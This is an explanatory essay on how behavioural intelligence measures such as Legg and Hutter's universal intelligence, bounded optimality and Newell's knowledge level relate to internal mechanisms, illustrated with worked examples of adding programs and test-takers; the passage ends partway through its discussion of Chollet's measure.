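# What behavioural measures of intelligence reveal, and do not reveal, about internal processes and representations

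## Behaviour, mechanism and representation

A behavioural measure of intelligence scores how well an agent's actions serve its goals. School examinations, chess ratings and the benchmarks that developers run on artificial intelligence (AI) systems all turn performance on tasks into a number. That number measures results but not the process behind them, and quite different processes can produce the same results. For example, a pupil who memorised last year's answers and a pupil who can work the problems out will get the same mark if the examiner reuses last year's paper.

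For most of their history, psychologists could study minds only from the outside, and AI researchers now face a similar difficulty. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, write that computer scientists have created systems they do not understand. Companies also withhold the training data and internal settings of many leading systems, so outsiders can often study only their behaviour.

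### Agents, policies and programs

An agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a thermostat or a chess computer. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives separate formal definitions of what an agent does and how it comes to do it.

A percept is one item of input to an agent. The *agent function* maps each history of percepts to one action, *f* : **O**ᵗ → **A**, where **O**ᵗ is the set of all percept histories that could have reached the agent by time *t*, and **A** is the set of actions open to it. Many researchers call this function the agent's *policy*. It is an abstract object, like an endless list, and it covers histories the agent will never encounter as well as those it does.

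The *agent program* is the particular procedure that produces the actions. At each time step, a machine runs the program on its current internal state and the newest percept, and returns an updated internal state and an action. Because the program receives only the newest percept, its internal state must hold anything it needs from earlier ones. Running the program on every possible history and recording the resulting actions would give the policy.

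A program running on a given machine produces only one policy, but different programs can produce the same policy. For example, adding a line of code that computes something and discards the result gives a second program with the same policy, provided the extra line does not delay any action. Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, whatever happens inside them.

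Delay counts as behaviour on these definitions, because an agent that is still computing performs a null action at that time step, and the policy includes the null action like any other. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would find the best move only after an astronomically long time, so under tournament rules its policy is to make no move until it loses on the clock. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a standard personal computer could play perfect tournament chess, so some policies cannot be produced by any program on a given machine.

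Cognitive scientists usually draw these distinctions using terms from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A supermarket cash register adds, because the rules that shoppers expect (the order of the goods does not change the bill, a refund cancels the price) are the rules of addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. The hardware level covers the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child with a pencil adds in the same way as a cash register. A policy belongs to the first level and a program to the second. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026),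 a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, equates Marr's top level with behaviour, meaning the system's input-output mapping and goal. This is close to Marr's definition, although he also wanted an argument that the mapping suits the task.

### Three ways to add

Take three programs, each of which receives two whole numbers and returns one.

The first looks up each answer in a table of the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The second does column addition, as taught in schools. It lines up the digits, adds the rightmost pair, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the 1 if there is one, and moves a column to the left. The third starts from the first number and counts up by the second, one at a time, as young children do on their fingers.

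An examiner who sets all 100 single-digit questions will give each program full marks. Larger numbers bring out the differences.

| Question | Table of 100 sums | Column addition | Counting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 15, one look-up | 15, one column | 15, 8 counts |
| 37 + 48 | no entry | 85, two columns | 85, 48 counts |
| 4,812 + 3,975 | no entry | 8,787, four columns | 8,787, 3,975 counts |

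A larger table would cover more sums, but all pairs of numbers up to 99 need 10,000 entries, all pairs up to 9,999 need 100 million, and any finite table leaves some sums out. Column addition and counting on work for any pair of numbers, given enough time and memory, and they always give the same answer. An extra digit adds only one column to column addition, but counting on then takes roughly ten times as many counts.

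The table and column addition have different policies that happen to coincide on a single-digit test, and one harder question is enough to tell them apart. Column addition and counting on are a more stubborn pair, because no list of answers, however long, will separate them. A stopwatch might. If each step takes a fixed time, counting on is slower for 2 + 9 than for 9 + 2, while column addition takes the same time for both. Psychologists use reaction times in this way, and error patterns too, to infer the steps of human thinking. By Russell and Subramanian's definitions, where delay is part of behaviour, the two methods even have different policies, and they count as equivalent only for an observer who records the answers alone. (A column adder that idled before each answer for as long as counting would have taken would defeat the stopwatch as well.)

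A behaviour's *mechanism* is the set of internal parts and steps that produce it, and different mechanisms can overlap. Column addition requires a single-digit sum at every column, and a program that adds this way may well look up each sum in a stored table of the same 100 entries. If so, it answers 7 + 8 in almost exactly the same way as the table program, and "it looks the answer up" is true of both. The column adder differs in having parts for carrying and for moving to the next column, most of which it doesn't use on a single-digit question.

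### Information that is present and information that a system uses

Programs work on representations, which Marr defined as formal systems that make certain information explicit. The numerals 37, 100101 and XXXVII all represent the number thirty-seven, in decimal, binary and Roman notation, but the choice of notation determines which operations are easy. In decimal it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and in binary whether it is a power of two. Multiplication is manageable in either but very awkward in Roman numerals.

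Nobody has written down the notation for a brain or a neural network, and researchers disagree about what should count as one. In *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things that can be true of an internal state. The state can carry information, meaning that it varies with something in the world. The information can be useful for the agent's goals. The state can hold the information in a usable format. And the system can actually use the state, so that it affects what happens downstream. A state can carry information without meeting the other three conditions. A rat looking for food in a maze may have internal states that track the texture of the walls but don't help it solve the maze. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but in a form that needs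 much more processing before it can guide most actions.

The word "representation" is used more or less strictly. On the most permissive reading that Baker and colleagues describe, a person's heart rate represents excitement or anxiety. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers sometimes apply the term to any intermediate pattern of activity in a network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts a loose usage for engineering purposes, but argues that a serious theory must explain how a state comes to have one definite content rather than just correlating with many things at once. It looks for that explanation partly in the later processes that use the state. For comparing behaviour with mechanism, a workable definition between these extremes is that a *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something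 and that the system uses, or can use, to stand for it.

When the column-addition program adds 37 and 48, it holds a carried 1 between the first column and the second. Changing that 1 to a 0 changes the answer from 85 to 75, which shows that the program uses the carried digit to compute the answer. The same program could also keep a tally of how many sums it has done that day, which no step of the program ever reads. Anyone who opened the program could find the tally, but changing it would not alter any answer, because the information is present but unused.

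Researchers carry out both kinds of inspection on neural networks. They train a *probe*, a small separate model, to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. They also make *causal interventions*, deliberately changing an internal state to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks from which a probe could reliably recover a linguistic property even though the networks could not use that property for their task. Even presence can be uncertain, because a probe may instead detect something that correlates with the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that did poorly on negated sentences, and concludes that they had probably picked up some other feature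 that went along with truth in the training examples.

### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units with weighted connections between them, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of their connections, combines them and passes on the result. After training, the weights normally stay fixed from one input to the next. The numbers the units take on for a particular input are the network's *activations*. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting billions of them in a large system to improve the network's results on some objective. Developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

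A *language model* is a network trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Language models underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most are *transformers*, which keep a list of numbers for each token and add to those numbers in each layer. Within a layer, attention components bring in information from other positions in the text, and a second kind of component transforms the numbers at each position separately.

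Marr's middle level, which covers algorithms and representations, is the hard one to describe for a neural network. Someone with full access can list every weight and activation, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without further interpretation this gives only a trivial account, in which the vectors inside the network are the representations and the pass from input to output is the algorithm. That account is true of any trained network, so it doesn't help someone find out whether a particular network adds numbers by carrying digits.

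Interpretability research tries to describe the internal processes that behavioural measures do not reveal. Barez and colleagues define it as trying to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. They reserve the term *mechanistic interpretability* for work that examines a network's internals and supports causal claims about them with interventions.

### Two questions to keep apart

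Answering 100 single-digit sums correctly does not show that a test-taker can carry, because a memorised table would give the same answers as column addition. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring mechanism from behaviour in this way, because two models with identical input-output behaviour may run radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. The warning applies fully to models that agree on the inputs tested, as the table and column addition do. It overreaches a little if "identical" covers every possible input, since a shortcut that always gave the same output would never break.

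Better evidence about a system's mechanism does not settle whether mechanism is part of what makes the system intelligent. Even if an examiner opened the machine and found that it looks sums up in a table, people could still disagree about whether this is a lesser kind of competence than working them out. Russell and Subramanian start from behaviour. They write of an agent that "what counts in the first instance is what it does", and not necessarily whether it thinks at all. Part of their reason is that this leaves room for systems that do the right thing without planning or reasoning, and gives designers more freedom in how they divide a system into parts. The phrase "in the first instance" qualifies the claim, since the paper offers it as a starting point for designing agents, and the program and the machine matter a great deal in its later definitions.

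Whether behaviour is good evidence of mechanism and whether mechanism matters to intelligence are separate questions. Someone may think behaviour is poor evidence of mechanism and not mind, because they think intelligence is only a matter of results. Another person may consider mechanism essential and also believe that a well-designed test will reveal it. The adding programs show why it helps to know which question is under discussion. We can fault the table without any view about mechanism, because its inability to add 37 and 48 is a fact about its behaviour. But column addition and counting on both always give the right answer, so ranking column addition higher requires an appeal either to speed, which is also behaviour, or to how the programs work internally.

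## Scores that depend only on behaviour

Anyone who grades an agent by its results has to decide which situations to include, what counts as success in each, and how to combine the results. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for doing all this. It expresses the common core they found in definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

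### The universal intelligence measure

The score of a policy π, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set E.

An *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game or a maze. At each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads a toss of two coins will give, and wins a dollar if it is right. Chess fits the same scheme if the environment rewards winning.

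V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent following policy π receives in environment μ, averaged over chance events. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. They also require that a computer program could calculate the probabilities of the environment's responses. E is the infinite set of all environments that meet these conditions.

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024,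 and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

Infinitely many environments cannot all carry the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They base this choice on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward the use of this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

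The formula favours breadth. Legg and Hutter reason that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

### From a program to a test result

We lose information about an agent's program when we describe the program only by its policy, again when we reduce that policy to an expected score, and again when we estimate that score with a finite test.

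The formula does not include the agent's program. The weight of an environment depends only on the environment and the reference machine. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards, and therefore the expected reward. Two programs that produce the same policy therefore have the same expected reward in every environment and the same total score.

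In the coin game with fair coins, the best guess is always 1. A program that prints 1 every round scores the same as one that works out the odds each time and arrives at 1. Speed doesn't affect the score either, because the agent and environment take turns and the next turn doesn't start until the agent has answered, so column addition scores the same as counting on.

**From policy to expected score.** Different policies can also have the same total score. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and two agents earn the following rewards.

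| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| Medium | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Complex | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Total | 7/8 | | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Agent A's best score is in the simple environment, and agent B gets everything right in the complex one. This difference would matter to someone choosing between them for a particular job, but both agents have the same total score of 0.60.

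Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that very different policies can score almost the same on a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. For any agent, a list can record what it would do in every possible history over its first *k* steps. A second agent can follow this list for *k* steps and then repeat one fixed action forever. The two scores differ by at most the share of the total weight that falls on rewards after step *k*. If each step counts 5% less than the one before, that share is 0.95 to the power *k*, or about 0.006 after 100 steps. This is a point about the measure rather than a practical way to cheat, because a list covering 100 steps would need more than 10³⁰ entries even if each step could bring only two different percepts.

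No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment, so a real test can only approximate the universal intelligence measure Υ. Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They randomly generated programs in a tiny programming language and used each one as an environment. Each extra bit halved a program's chance of being generated, so the average needed no further weighting. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps between actions, then averaged the agent's rewards from a single trial in each remaining environment. Most agents faced 10,000 samples per test.

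The results came with error bars, and the agents' ranking depended on how long each trial lasted. The most sophisticated agent, MC-AIXI, builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. It ranked first when trials lasted 100,000 turns but not when they were shorter, apparently because its model takes a long time to learn.

Ordinary tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one agent has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 55% chance, the weaker agent will match or beat the stronger one on about one in twelve tests of 100 independent questions.

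### The case for leaving the internals out

A measure that depends only on behaviour can compare agents whose internals have nothing in common. Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent covers an algorithm, a function that no computer could calculate, and "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". Their scale runs from an agent that acts at random to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which achieves the highest possible score but could not run on any computer.

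A score that depends only on behaviour also lets researchers measure intelligence before they agree on how it works. Many psychologists define intelligence as a set of mental abilities, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter define it as the effect of such abilities, which allows for abilities that humans may lack. Likewise, understanding matters to them only to the extent that it changes performance, and it makes no difference to them whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of answers.

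Tests designed for humans rely on hidden assumptions about the mind. An IQ test samples only a few kinds of puzzle, and its makers assume that the person taking it doesn't solve them with tricks that work only on those puzzles. Legg and Hutter point out that this assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape, but may be false for a computer. A machine built from separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be able to do almost nothing else. Their measure avoids the assumption by covering a very wide range of environments.

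Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, gives a more practical reason for judging intelligence by external behaviour. The method is objective and avoids aspects of the human mind that nobody understands well. The alternative of calling a system intelligent because it uses AI methods is circular, since those methods are called AI because they were designed to produce intelligent behaviour. Molina adds, however, that researchers do not agree on which tasks to include in a combined score or how to weight them. Universal intelligence settles the first question by including every computable task, but its weights are harder to justify.

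### Does the ranking depend on an arbitrary choice?

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine. A program for one machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator, whatever the program. Mathematicians usually regard this difference as minor, but small changes in length have a large effect on weight, and a 20-bit translator can alter a weight by a factor of about a million.

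In the three-environment example, suppose a different machine swaps the weights of the simple and complex environments. Agent A now scores 0.45 and agent B about 0.79, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of reference machine can distort scores without limit. In their example, an environment's rewards depend only on the agent's first action. If it is the action AIXI would take, the agent gets the lowest reward for ever, and otherwise it gets the highest. They construct a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine AIXI, still using its original reference machine for its own reasoning, scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to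 the maximum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states more generally that the right choice of machine can make any single environment determine an agent's score almost completely.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related complaint that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Some imbalance of this kind is unavoidable. If infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, a finite number of environments must account for nearly all of it, and the choice of reference machine determines which ones.

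Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking. They suggested using only very simple machines, and expected that switching between these would matter little for highly intelligent agents. The machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Müller tried to define one in 2010 by comparing how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a machine to have a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of standard machine is also arbitrary.

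Legg and Veness's experiments offer some reassurance. In the longest trials on the first reference machine they tried, a very simple one, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected. Changing the number of symbols, the order of the outputs or the time limit made little difference to the general pattern. They rightly count this as a single data point, because all the variations were small changes to one machine.

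Another reply is to accept the dependence and use it. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) notes that a reference machine can be read as a record of what an observer already knows, and proposes the physical universe as the machine. Legg and Veness similarly suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that common problems carry more weight. This seems the most useful reply for anyone building a test, but the test then measures how well an agent suits our world, and someone still has to decide what our world is like.

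The objection weakens the claim that Υ ranks all agents on one objective scale, but two programs with the same policy still get the same score whichever machine we choose.

### Bounded optimality

Universal intelligence sets no limit on how long an agent may think. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is already subject to them, so the definition need not mention them. If a new kind of computing removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting, enormously powerful machines were intelligent.

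Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that designers could actually meet, so they put the limits in. They call an agent *bounded optimal* if no other program that could run on its machine would do better on average in the environments it is meant for:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, V is the expected value of the results, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V. A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, follows the best policy, whether or not any machine could carry it out.

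The time a program takes to choose an action affects which program is best. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, three procedures for choosing an action take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. With a fixed deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure, because the slowest one would not finish. On a processor twice as fast, the slowest procedure would take 3.5 seconds and become the best choice. In their simulation of a mail-sorting machine that must read each address before the next letter arrives, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

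Knowing a machine's memory and speed can also rule out some programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the size in Russell and Subramanian's chess example, holds about 67 million bits, fewer than one for each entry in the 100-million-entry table of sums up to 9,999 + 9,999. If it answers all these sums correctly without outside storage, it cannot be reading them from a plain table. Column addition and counting on would both fit in its memory. A tight deadline might rule out counting on, but not other methods that were fast enough.

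More than one program can earn even the highest possible score. Russell and Subramanian define a program's value as the value of the policy it produces on its machine, so two programs that produce the same policy on the same machine tie. Programs with different policies can also tie. Suppose the deadline falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent acts on the best recommendation it has at the deadline. Russell and Subramanian calculate that running the quick, medium and slow procedures in that order is worth 0.25. Only the quick one has finished by the deadline half the time (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10), the medium one has finished too three times in ten (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), and the slow one never finishes.

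Running the medium procedure alone also has an expected score of 0.25, because it finishes in time on half of all occasions and then scores 0.5. No other arrangement of the three procedures does better, so both programs are bounded optimal among those built from them. They have the same expected score even though they behave differently, since after 3 seconds only one has a recommendation. The score also does not depend on how the medium procedure reaches its answer. Russell and Subramanian treat each procedure as a black box with a running time and a quality, so a neural network and a set of hand-written rules with the same running time and quality would be interchangeable.

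## Knowledge and the ability to use it

An agent's results depend on what it knows as well as on how well it reasons. A doctor who has never heard of a disease will not diagnose it. Another doctor may have read about it years ago but fail to think of it when the patient comes in. Both get the case wrong, so a measure based only on results, such as universal intelligence or bounded optimality, treats them alike. We may still want to tell them apart, because the first doctor needs a textbook and the second may need a checklist or a longer appointment.

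### The knowledge level

Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including the voltages in its circuits, its logic gates and its program. A programmer can usually ignore the voltages. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, argued that there is one more level above the program. A description at this *knowledge level* gives an agent's goals, its knowledge and the actions it can perform, but not how it stores its knowledge or works out what to do.

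A single law, the *principle of rationality*, connects the three parts. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. People rely on this principle all the time. If a friend knows about cars and wants to help, we can expect him to fix our car without having a theory of his brain.

The principle does not define a best action. If two actions both lead to the goal, the agent may take either, and an extra rule favours actions that serve two goals at once. Neither rule determines what the agent does when its goals conflict. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a man must open one of two doors, with a tiger that will kill him behind one and a woman he will marry behind the other. The princess who loves him knows which is which and signals to him, but the woman is her chief rival. Even if we knew everything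 the princess knows and wants, we could not determine which door she chose. A knowledge-level description, unlike a program, can therefore fit several policies. Newell accepts this and calls the knowledge level "radically incomplete".

Newell also separates an agent's knowledge from the representations that hold it. In one puzzle, two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to decide whether dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares can exactly cover the remaining 62. A program that represents the problem as possible arrangements of dominoes has a huge number to try. A program that represents it as a count of black and white squares finishes almost at once. Opposite corners are the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain, and the dominoes cannot cover them all because each covers one square of each colour. The rules of the puzzle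 determine the answer in both cases, but the second representation lets a program reach it with much less computation. Newell summarises this as "Representation = Knowledge + Access".

On this view, an agent knows everything that follows from what it has stored, including conclusions it has never drawn. This is plainly false of people, who can learn the axioms of geometry without knowing every theorem. Newell replies that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is good for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of numbers, but poor for predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. To explain the failures, we have to look below the knowledge level, at the program's memory, its searches and the time they take.

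A system's *possessed knowledge* is whatever it stores in some form, whether or not it affects what the system does. Its *available knowledge* is the part it can use in the current task. The second doctor possessed the relevant fact, but it was not available to her during the appointment. Newell's notion of knowledge falls between the two, since he counts knowledge as present if some process in the system could extract it, even if that process is too slow to be useful.

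### Intelligence as the use of what one knows

*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) uses this description to define intelligence as the degree to which a system approximates a knowledge-level system. A perfectly intelligent system would apply all its relevant knowledge to every choice. That would take unlimited internal resources, so a real system with many goals and a large body of knowledge can only come close.

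Generality is separate from intelligence under this definition. A system is more general if it can pursue a wider range of goals, acquire and use a wider range of knowledge, and interact with its surroundings in more ways. Its intelligence is how well it applies its knowledge within that range. A thermostat that knows the temperature of the room and the temperature its owner wants, and acts on both every time, is almost perfectly intelligent by this definition but has almost no generality.

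Many people will think that result is wrong, and Rosenbloom and colleagues admit that their definition is "not uncontroversial". They do not have to credit the thermostat with *general* intelligence, which they define as a good approximation to the knowledge level across a sufficiently broad set of goals and knowledge. The measure in *Universal Intelligence* includes breadth in intelligence itself. Under that measure, an agent may need knowledge to do well, but knowledge alone is not sufficient for intelligence. Neither definition gives a system credit for knowledge it fails to use.

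Newell mentions a chess program that cannot avoid a draw because it lacks the rule about repeated positions. The draw lowers any score based on results, but it does not count against the program's intelligence as Rosenbloom and colleagues define it, because their definition concerns only how well a program uses the knowledge it has. If the program contained the rule but ran out of time before applying it, the game would end the same way, but the program would fall short in intelligence by their definition.

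John Laird returned to the idea in a 2020 commentary, *Intelligence, Knowledge and Human-like Intelligence*. He equates intelligence with rationality, meaning that an agent uses its available knowledge to select the best actions for its goals. This standard is stricter than Newell's original principle, under which any action that leads to the goal is sufficient.

It follows from the definition that the better a system uses its knowledge, the less its behaviour reveals about how it works. Newell credits the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon with the underlying idea that an organism hides its internal structure when it adapts well to a task. Its behaviour then depends on the task and on what it knows and wants. Most clues to the mechanism come from its limits. Young and West (2018) point out in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* that if someone knows the answer to a question,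 we can predict that they will answer it, but how long they take depends on how they store and retrieve the answer.

### Three test-takers with the same score

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each requiring a single fact, and nobody guesses. Three people could all score 60 in different ways. A knows 60 of the facts and uses all of them, B knows all 100 but uses only 60% of them, and C knows 80 and uses 75% of them.

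| Test-taker | Facts known | Share used | Score | Score after learning the missing facts | Score if it used every fact it already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100% | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| B | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| C | 80 | 75% | 60 | 75 | 80 |

The fifth column is based on the assumption that each test-taker uses the new facts at the same rate as the old ones. A teacher with one free place on a revision course should give it to A, who would gain 40 marks. The course would do nothing for B, who needs help with recall. The teacher cannot tell this from the scores, because all three test-takers scored 60. By Rosenbloom and colleagues' definition, A is the most intelligent of the three and B the least, although B knows the most.

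The score here is the number of facts known multiplied by the share used, so the score alone cannot determine both, but it does set a minimum for each. Someone who scores 60 out of 100 without guessing must know at least 60 of the facts and must have used at least 60% of the facts they know. Guessing lowers these minimums. If each question offered a choice of four answers, someone who knew 47 and guessed the other 53 would expect about 13 correct guesses, and would also score about 60.

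Teaching everyone the missing facts and testing them again would separate A, B and C. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues describe similar experiments on AI systems, in which researchers vary a system's knowledge to find out how effectively the system uses it. This is usually easy within a single design, because researchers can run the system with and without a particular piece of knowledge. Comparing two designs is harder, because each may represent the same knowledge differently. An unchanged score is also ambiguous. If B still scores 60 after the course, B may have already known the facts or may have failed to learn them.

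### Looking answers up and working them out

In the example, a test-taker either has the relevant fact or cannot answer. Real agents can often work out an answer they have never stored, in which case their results depend on how much time they have.

Suppose the program that adds by counting on from the first number makes one count per second, and the examiner allows five seconds for each of the 100 single-digit sums. The program finishes in time only when the second number is 5 or less, which is true of 60 of the sums. A table containing only those 60 sums gets the same questions right. If the examiner allows nine seconds, the counting program gets all 100 right and the table still gets 60.

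In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell described a trade-off between *preparation*, storing knowledge in advance, and *deliberation*, searching for an answer when the agent needs one. An agent can reach the same level of performance with a lot of one and little of the other. In chess, one of his examples, a human master recognises tens of thousands of familiar patterns and considers relatively few positions before moving. The strongest chess computers of the late 1980s had far less stored knowledge of that kind but searched at least a hundred thousand positions a second. Because a chess rating depends on wins, draws and losses, it does not distinguish between these two ways of playing well.

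No agent could prepare in advance all the knowledge it might need. Newell lists some of the questions a player could ask about one chess position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could do so next move, and whether it could if the bishop moved. The list has no end, so a table of the answers would have to be infinite. The agent therefore has to generate knowledge as it goes along, and to be selective about what it generates.

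Soar, the system that Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird helped to develop, makes a choice directly if its stored rules are enough to settle it. Otherwise, it reaches an *impasse* and creates a subgoal to resolve it, for instance by trying out the competing options and evaluating the results. Soar then stores a new rule that summarises what it worked out, a process called *chunking*. When a similar situation comes up again, Soar applies the rule at once, without a search.

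Whether Soar has learned anything new by doing this depends on what we count as knowledge. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich proposes judging a program's knowledge by what it would do if it had unlimited time and memory before each action. If that behaviour changes, the program has learned at the knowledge level. If the program only becomes more efficient, he calls the change *symbol-level learning*, after Newell's name for the level of programs.

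One of Dietterich's examples is a program that decides whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a general theory from which it can slowly prove the right answer for any pair of objects. From a training example it derives the shortcut of multiplying each object's volume by its density and checking that the top one is lighter. An object with volume 3 and density 2 can go on one with volume 5 and density 4, because 6 is less than 20. The program now answers much faster, but it has gained no knowledge, because with unlimited time it would have given the same answers before. A simple database program does gain knowledge when someone types in that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, although few people would call this learning. It can now answer that Socrates is mortal, which it could not have worked out earlier even with unlimited time.

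The adding programs can improve in both ways. If the counting program starts from the larger number, 2 + 9 takes two counts instead of nine. Its score under the five-second limit rises from 60 to 84, because it now fails only when both numbers are 6 or more. This is symbol-level learning, since the program could already do every sum given enough time. If someone adds the 24 sums it gained to the table, the table program's score also rises from 60 to 84, but through knowledge-level learning. The two programs have the same scores before and after, so the improvement does not show which kind of learning occurred.

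Researchers have improved programs both by adding knowledge and by improving the ability to use it. Newell cites MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s whose main contribution was to capture what medical experts know. Its reasoning method adapted one that researchers already understood well. Hans Berliner greatly improved his backgammon program by removing abrupt jumps in how it evaluated positions, without adding to anyone's account of what there is to know about the game.

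Dietterich classes chunking as symbol-level learning and argues that it does not solve the problem of acquiring new knowledge. The experience of Soar's developers is broadly consistent with this. Rosenbloom and colleagues judge that Soar copes well with knowledge of how to do things, but they see significant open questions about its knowledge of facts and past events. They attribute these mainly to Soar learning only by chunking.

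Nobody can give a program unlimited time, but Dietterich observes that a researcher can often apply his distinction by inspecting the program to determine whether more time would change its choices. For example, the researcher can see that a table has only 60 entries, or that a counting procedure has no upper limit. The program's score does not include this information.

### Allowing for what an agent was given

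Rosenbloom and colleagues compare what a system does with what it knows. Another approach is to ask how much help the system needed to reach its level of performance. Laird and colleagues worry that an agent may do well because its builders were clever about the knowledge they put in, rather than because the underlying system has much merit. They therefore distinguish a system's fixed architecture from the knowledge its builders supplied and the knowledge it learned, and they want evaluators to control for differences in what the builders supplied. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored a comparison of four architectures on a few tasks in a single field, and Laird and colleagues count the difficulty of controlling for prior knowledge among its lessons.

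François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the correction part of a formal measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, so skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, and leaving out the weights and averages in the full formula, the measure is proportional to

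generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the relevant information the system has before training, and *experience* is the relevant information it receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* reflects how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of the same difficulty. Both started with 5 units of priors, but the first needed 15 units of experience and the second needed 35. Their totals are 20 and 40, so the first system gets twice the credit.

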